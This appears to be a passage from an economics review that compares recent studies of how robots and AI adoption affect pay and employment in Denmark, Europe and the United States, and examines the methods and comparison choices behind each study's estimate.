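Workers without degrees probably lost more than the average worker, but even a loss twice the national estimate would explain less than half of their shortfall. Imports from China eliminated about two and a half times as many jobs in exposed American areas as robots did.

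These findings do not rule out that automation in general holds down wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains about half of the change in pay between groups of workers, but their estimate also covers software and dedicated machinery, which are far more common than robots. The robot studies measure the effects of one kind of automation that researchers can count, and they show that it can lower pay well beyond the firms that buy the robots. The total effect also depends on how many machines there are. In the most aggressive forecast that Acemoglu and Restrepo considered, the United States would add 5.25 robots per thousand workers between 2015 and 2025, about five times the increase from 1993 to 2007. Their estimates imply that this would lower wage growth over the decade by about 2 percentage points.

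## AI adoption and pay

Robots could do only limited damage to American pay because there were few of them, but AI has spread much faster. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, found that the share of surveyed Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025.

Economists measure AI's effect on pay in two ways. Some compare firms or workers that use AI with similar ones that don't. Others compare occupations by exposure, a score for how much of a job's work AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it for that.

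Suppose AI lowers the going wage for translators by 5%, but firms that use it pay their translators 1% more than other firms do. Comparing the two groups of firms shows a gain of 1%. Comparing translators with nurses, whose pay AI hasn't affected, shows a loss of between 4% and 5%. Both results are correct, but only the comparison with nurses shows that AI has made translators worse off.

### European firms that use AI

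*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) links a yearly survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States to company accounts for 2019 to 2024. Managers report whether their firm uses big data analytics or AI in any part of the business. Much of the technology this covers is therefore older than chatbots, including machine learning and software that automates office routines.

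Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and more innovative, so comparing them with other firms raises the same selection problem as in the robot studies. Output per employee was about 16% higher at adopters than at other firms of similar size and age in the same country, industry and year. The gap shrank to 2.8% when the researchers also accounted for investment, profits, debt and assets.

To get closer to a causal effect, the researchers matched each European firm with five American firms in the same industry and size class. These were the firms most similar to it in investment per worker, whether they had issued shares or bonds, whether they had introduced new products or processes, and whether managers tracked performance against formal targets. If most of the five used AI, the European firm counted as an adopter, whether or not it used AI itself. The idea is that American firms' choices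 don't depend on European conditions.

| Difference from other firms, with controls | Firms that say they use AI | Firms whose American matches mostly use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output per employee | +2.8% | +4.1% |
| Employment | +7.9% | −1.2%, not clearly different from zero |
| Average pay per employee | +6.9% | +3.3% |

Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that AI raises labor productivity by 4% without reducing employment, and they present the productivity figure as causal. They also report that firms that adopt AI pay higher wages, and suggest that workers have benefited.

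The pay result is best read as an association. The right-hand column compares European firms that resemble American AI users with firms that don't. A firm that innovates and tracks its performance closely may pay more for reasons unrelated to AI, and the regression doesn't control for either trait. The regression also compares different firms instead of following the same firms before and after adoption.

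The pay difference is also suspiciously large. Pay is 3.3% higher where output per employee is 4.1% higher, which is an elasticity of about 0.8. Most studies of rent sharing find elasticities between 0.05 and 0.15. In the left-hand column the elasticity would be about 2.5. Firms that adopt AI probably employ more highly skilled people, who would earn more at any firm.

These objections also weaken the productivity estimate. The method treats every firm in the matched group as an adopter, although some of them don't use AI and some firms outside the group do. If firms in the group were 30 percentage points more likely to use AI, a 4.1% difference would imply that it raises productivity by about 14% at the firms that adopt it. That is hard to reconcile with what executives report. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States,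 Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) studies chatbot use in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to monthly pay records. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect early, including software developers, accountants, office clerks, journalists and teachers. Most of them negotiate their pay with their employer every year, so raises had time to appear.

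About 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots. Where the employer encouraged them, bought its own version and trained staff, 93% had used one and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. The average saving was much smaller, about 3% of working time in the version of the study published a year earlier (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025).

Chatbot users earned more than similar workers in the same occupation, about 9% more if their employer encouraged the tools and 4% more if not, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how each group's earnings, hourly wages and hours changed after that month and found no difference. Their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% after two years. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day, for those who said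 they saved over an hour a day, and in each of the 11 occupations, though the estimates for single occupations are less precise.

The Danish findings are a reason for caution about the European result. Comparing Danish workers at a single point in time would have shown AI users earning 4% to 9% more, entirely because of who chose to use the tools. Economists faced the same problem with office computers, whose users earned more in the 1980s largely because better-paid people got computers first.

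### How much of the saved time reaches pay

Humlum and Vestergaard also asked workers whether AI had changed their earnings. Among chatbot users, 97.7% said it hadn't. The average reported gain was between 0% and 0.5%, depending on the occupation and on what the employer did to promote the tools.

If the 3% of time saved all became extra output, a raise of 0.5% would imply an elasticity of pay to productivity of about 0.17, and a raise of 0.25% would imply about 0.08. Both are roughly in line with the usual elasticity of 0.1, but the pay records can't confirm that firms are sharing the gains at this rate. At an elasticity of 0.1, a 3% productivity gain would raise pay by 0.3%, or $180 a year for someone earning $60,000, which is far too little for the study to detect. The result rules out a large raise but is consistent with either ordinary rent sharing or none.

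The gain in output may also be smaller than 3%. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and some of those tasks exist only because of AI. Teachers, for example, reported having to detect homework written with AI. Around 35% of the new AI-related work consisted of checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Workers may also overestimate the time they save.

It is odd that heavy users saw no gain in pay. If a worker becomes more productive through her own skill with a chatbot, other employers should be willing to pay for that skill, so a competitive market would raise her wage. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some workers may accept the same pay because the work has become easier or more interesting. Rigid pay scales can't be the whole explanation, since software developers and marketers, who bargain individually, saw no larger pay gains than teachers,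 whose unions negotiate pay centrally.

Employers seem to be asking for AI skills without paying more for them. In a survey by the pay-data company Payscale, 61% of organizations had added AI skills to existing jobs, while 55% had not changed pay for such skills, according to EconoTimes' *Payscale Survey Finds 55% of Organizations Made No AI Pay Changes*.

In the Danish records, chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation since 2022, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. But most of the other workers had stayed in the same occupation. People usually change occupation because the new one pays better, so some of the 12-point difference would have appeared without chatbots. Too few users changed occupation, also, to raise users' average earnings.

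The study compares AI users with nonusers, so it could miss a change in the going wage that affected both. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for such a change and found that only 0.5% of nonusers thought AI had affected their pay, and that the 11 occupations' combined share of all hours and earnings in Denmark held steady at 20%. A large fall in the going wage for exposed work there is therefore unlikely, at least up to December 2024, when the records end.

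### Danish firms by late 2025

Bonin and colleagues followed Danish firms for another year. They identified firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022. They then measured how far employment departed from that trend, compared with firms in the same industry that didn't use AI.

By late 2025, employment at firms that had adopted AI was about 11% lower than it would otherwise have been. The whole shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time workers, where employment was about 15% lower than it would have been without adoption. Adopters hired fewer people but did not dismiss more, and adoption did not affect wages. Employment at adopters was 25% lower than without adoption in AI-exposed occupations and 7% lower in other occupations.

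Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this, and a weakness in their method could affect the size of their estimate. Robot adopters were growing unusually fast before they bought robots. If AI adopters were also growing unusually fast before they adopted AI, their growth may simply have returned to normal. A firm that grew 6% a year in 2021 and 2022 and then 2% a year would be 11% below its old path after three years of slower growth, even if AI had no effect on it.

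The 11% is also hard to reconcile with Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots had changed by less than 2% by the end of 2024. Bonin and colleagues find a gap of 6% after two years, so the extra year of data explains only part of the difference. Humlum and Vestergaard also study a different treatment, which is whether a workplace encourages chatbots. Many people may use chatbots at workplaces that don't encourage them, which would hide an effect in this comparison.

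The two Danish studies do agree that pay didn't rise or fall at firms that took up AI. If small firms need fewer people because of AI, they have kept the savings or passed them to customers.

### Lower pay in exposed American occupations

The picture is less calm in the United States. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found that pay in occupations exposed to AI has fallen behind pay in others since ChatGPT came out. They scored each occupation from 0 to 1 by the share of its tasks that a language model could do or speed up, and studied industries that rely on office and professional work, such as finance and information. Their main regression for government wage data is

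$$\ln w_{ojt} = \alpha_{oj} + \lambda_{jt} + \beta_t\,AI_o + \theta_t\,WFH_o + \varepsilon_{ojt}$$

where $w_{ojt}$ is the median hourly wage in occupation $o$, industry $j$ and year $t$, after inflation. As in the robot regressions, $\alpha_{oj}$ and $\lambda_{jt}$ account for permanent differences and industry-wide changes. $AI_o$ is the exposure score, and $WFH_o$ measures how often employers offered remote work in the occupation before ChatGPT, since remote work could also have changed pay. $\beta_t$ shows how far pay in exposed occupations had fallen behind by year $t$.

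The data on jobs and starting pay at individual firms come from records that the company Revelio assembles from online résumés and job advertisements. The table compares an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the 10th.

| Outcome | Difference since ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, government survey, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay in job advertisements, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay in new jobs, 2026 | −10.8% |
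| Employment, government survey | no clear change |
| Share of workers leaving their employer each year | −3.0 points, or 18.6% less than before |
| Share moving straight to another job | −2.8 points, or 28.8% less than before |
| Share leaving and staying out of work | no clear change |

These are all relative changes, so a 4.9% shortfall could mean that exposed workers got smaller raises, not pay cuts. Starting pay fell by 7.5% in junior positions by 2026 and by 3.2% in mid-level ones, with no clear change in senior ones. Within junior positions, it fell at every age, including for people over 40.

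Azar and colleagues think that workers exposed to AI have fewer good offers from other employers. Many people get raises by changing jobs, and an employer has less reason to pay more when it knows its staff have nowhere better to go. This fits EPI's argument that weak bargaining power is what makes AI threatening. Azar and colleagues also found that workers' decisions to leave have become less sensitive to what their employer pays, especially in the most exposed occupations, which they interpret as a sign of growing monopsony power.

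Azar and colleagues' own figures don't support monopsony as the reason that exposed workers fell behind. In the monopsony model, the change would cut pay in the most exposed fifth of the range from about 91 cents of each extra dollar a worker brings in to 85 cents, and in the least exposed fifth from 79 cents to 73. Those are cuts of about 6% and 7%, so the change can't explain why the most exposed workers lost ground to the least exposed. Weaker demand for the work is a likelier cause. Azar and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and accept that weaker demand could also explain why fewer people move.

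The starting-pay figure is also somewhat uncertain, because Revelio estimates much of it from job titles, salary websites and other sources. Advertised pay, which comes directly from employers' postings, fell nearly as much.

### Why other studies find no loss

Davis's *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, February 2026) plotted wage growth since late 2022 against AI exposure for 205 occupations and found an almost perfectly flat trend line. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings had risen in highly exposed occupations, with no change in unemployment.

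The most important difference is probably that Azar and colleagues compare occupations within the same industry, while Davis compares them across the economy. If, for example, three-quarters of exposed workers were in software and finance and three-quarters of less exposed workers were in other industries, Davis's comparison would partly reflect differences between those industries.

| Wage growth | Software and finance | Other industries | Average for the group |
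|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | +6% | +2% | +5% |
| Less exposed occupations | +8% | +4% | +5% |

Pay growth for workers exposed to AI could trail their colleagues' by two percentage points in every industry and still match it on average, if exposed workers were concentrated in industries where pay is growing fast. Something like this has happened. Davis reports that average weekly wages rose 16.7% in computer systems design after fall 2022, compared with 7.5% nationwide.

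Which comparison is better depends on why pay grew so fast in those industries, which neither study settles. If AI made software companies more productive and they raised everyone's pay, Azar and colleagues' method removes a benefit of AI and overstates the harm. If pay there rose for some other reason, Davis's flat line does not show a real loss to exposed workers.

The size of the wage shortfall that Azar and colleagues estimate also depends largely on how they weight occupations. They give extra weight to occupations that make the exposed and less exposed groups more alike, which yields an average shortfall of 4.6% since ChatGPT's release. Without those weights, the shortfall is about 1.3%, and with a different version of them it is about 6.8%.

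Changes in who works in an occupation can distort its average pay, as they can at firms with robots. If employers have hired fewer beginners, the resulting rise in average pay could hide some losses in Davis's data. Azar and colleagues found that adjusting for new hires' education, experience, sex and race hardly changed their estimate of starting pay.

The two analyses agree more closely on which workers are at risk. Davis measured each occupation's experience premium, the gap between what experienced and entry-level workers earn. At the median premium of 40%, AI exposure made almost no difference to wage growth. In occupations with no premium, wage growth was 0.28 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in exposure, while in those with some of the highest premiums it was 0.2 points higher. Davis attributes this to AI being able to replace what people learn from textbooks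 but not what they learn on the job. That fits Azar and colleagues' finding that junior positions lost the most.

### What payroll records show

Payroll records are a better source on pay than estimates from job titles. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Trends in base pay, adjusted for inflation, hardly differed by exposure or age.

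A separate analysis covered only new hires, so that having fewer beginners on the payroll couldn't distort the average. For young hires, starting pay showed no obvious relationship with exposure to AI. For older ones, it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. These results, which come from ADP's records of what employers actually paid, contradict Azar and colleagues' finding that starting pay fell by about 11%. But workers who stayed with the same firm got somewhat smaller raises in exposed jobs, which is closer to the government wage data.

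The records cover only base pay, so they miss bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the highly paid jobs that AI affects most. The sample also leans toward larger firms, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early facts, not causal estimates. The gap in young workers' employment roughly halves when the researchers account for how many people in each occupation have degrees.

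The largest estimated pay losses come from *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a white paper by the investment firm Apollo Global Management. It compares occupations by how much people actually use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for their tasks, and reports that real wage growth was 6.7% slower in high-use occupations. The regression measures the level of pay, so this means that pay has averaged roughly 6.5% less since 2023 than it otherwise would have, not that the gap grows by 6.7% every year. The high-use group contains only 11 occupations, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026), and anything else that affected their pay after the pandemic would look like an effect of AI. The estimate for service workers, a fall of 24%, comes from an even smaller sample and isn't credible.

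### A different group of workers

Robots took over work done mostly by people without degrees, and American workers without a college education lost the most where robots arrived. By contrast, higher-paid workers are more exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in every occupation in the least exposed fifth, graduates make up no more than 35% of workers. Monroe (2025), in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers*, also links greater exposure to higher wages, depending on how people use the technology. In South Korea, about 52% of workers use generative AI for their jobs. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that use there rises with income and is highest among professionals, managers and office staff, and much lower among manual, service and sales workers.

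Job losses at Danish adopters were also sharpest among young university graduates. Azar and colleagues suggest that AI may be starting to reverse the long rise in demand for educated workers. In separate work, they link part of the recent fall in the college wage premium to AI.

A smaller college premium would not by itself help workers without a degree. The premium can shrink because graduates' pay grows more slowly, as it would if pay fell in occupations exposed to AI. Graduates who can't find professional work may also take jobs that other workers would have had, which is the ripple effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model.

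Many jobs exposed to AI, such as customer service and office clerk jobs, don't require a degree. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers are graduates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell behind in exposed jobs for workers up to age 30, not just those under 26. They suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates. Edlich and Slok found the clearest pay losses, about 10.7%, in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and no detectable losses in the highest-paid quarter. Their sample is too small to show how large the difference is, but AI could still affect low-paid workers even though most of them don't use it.
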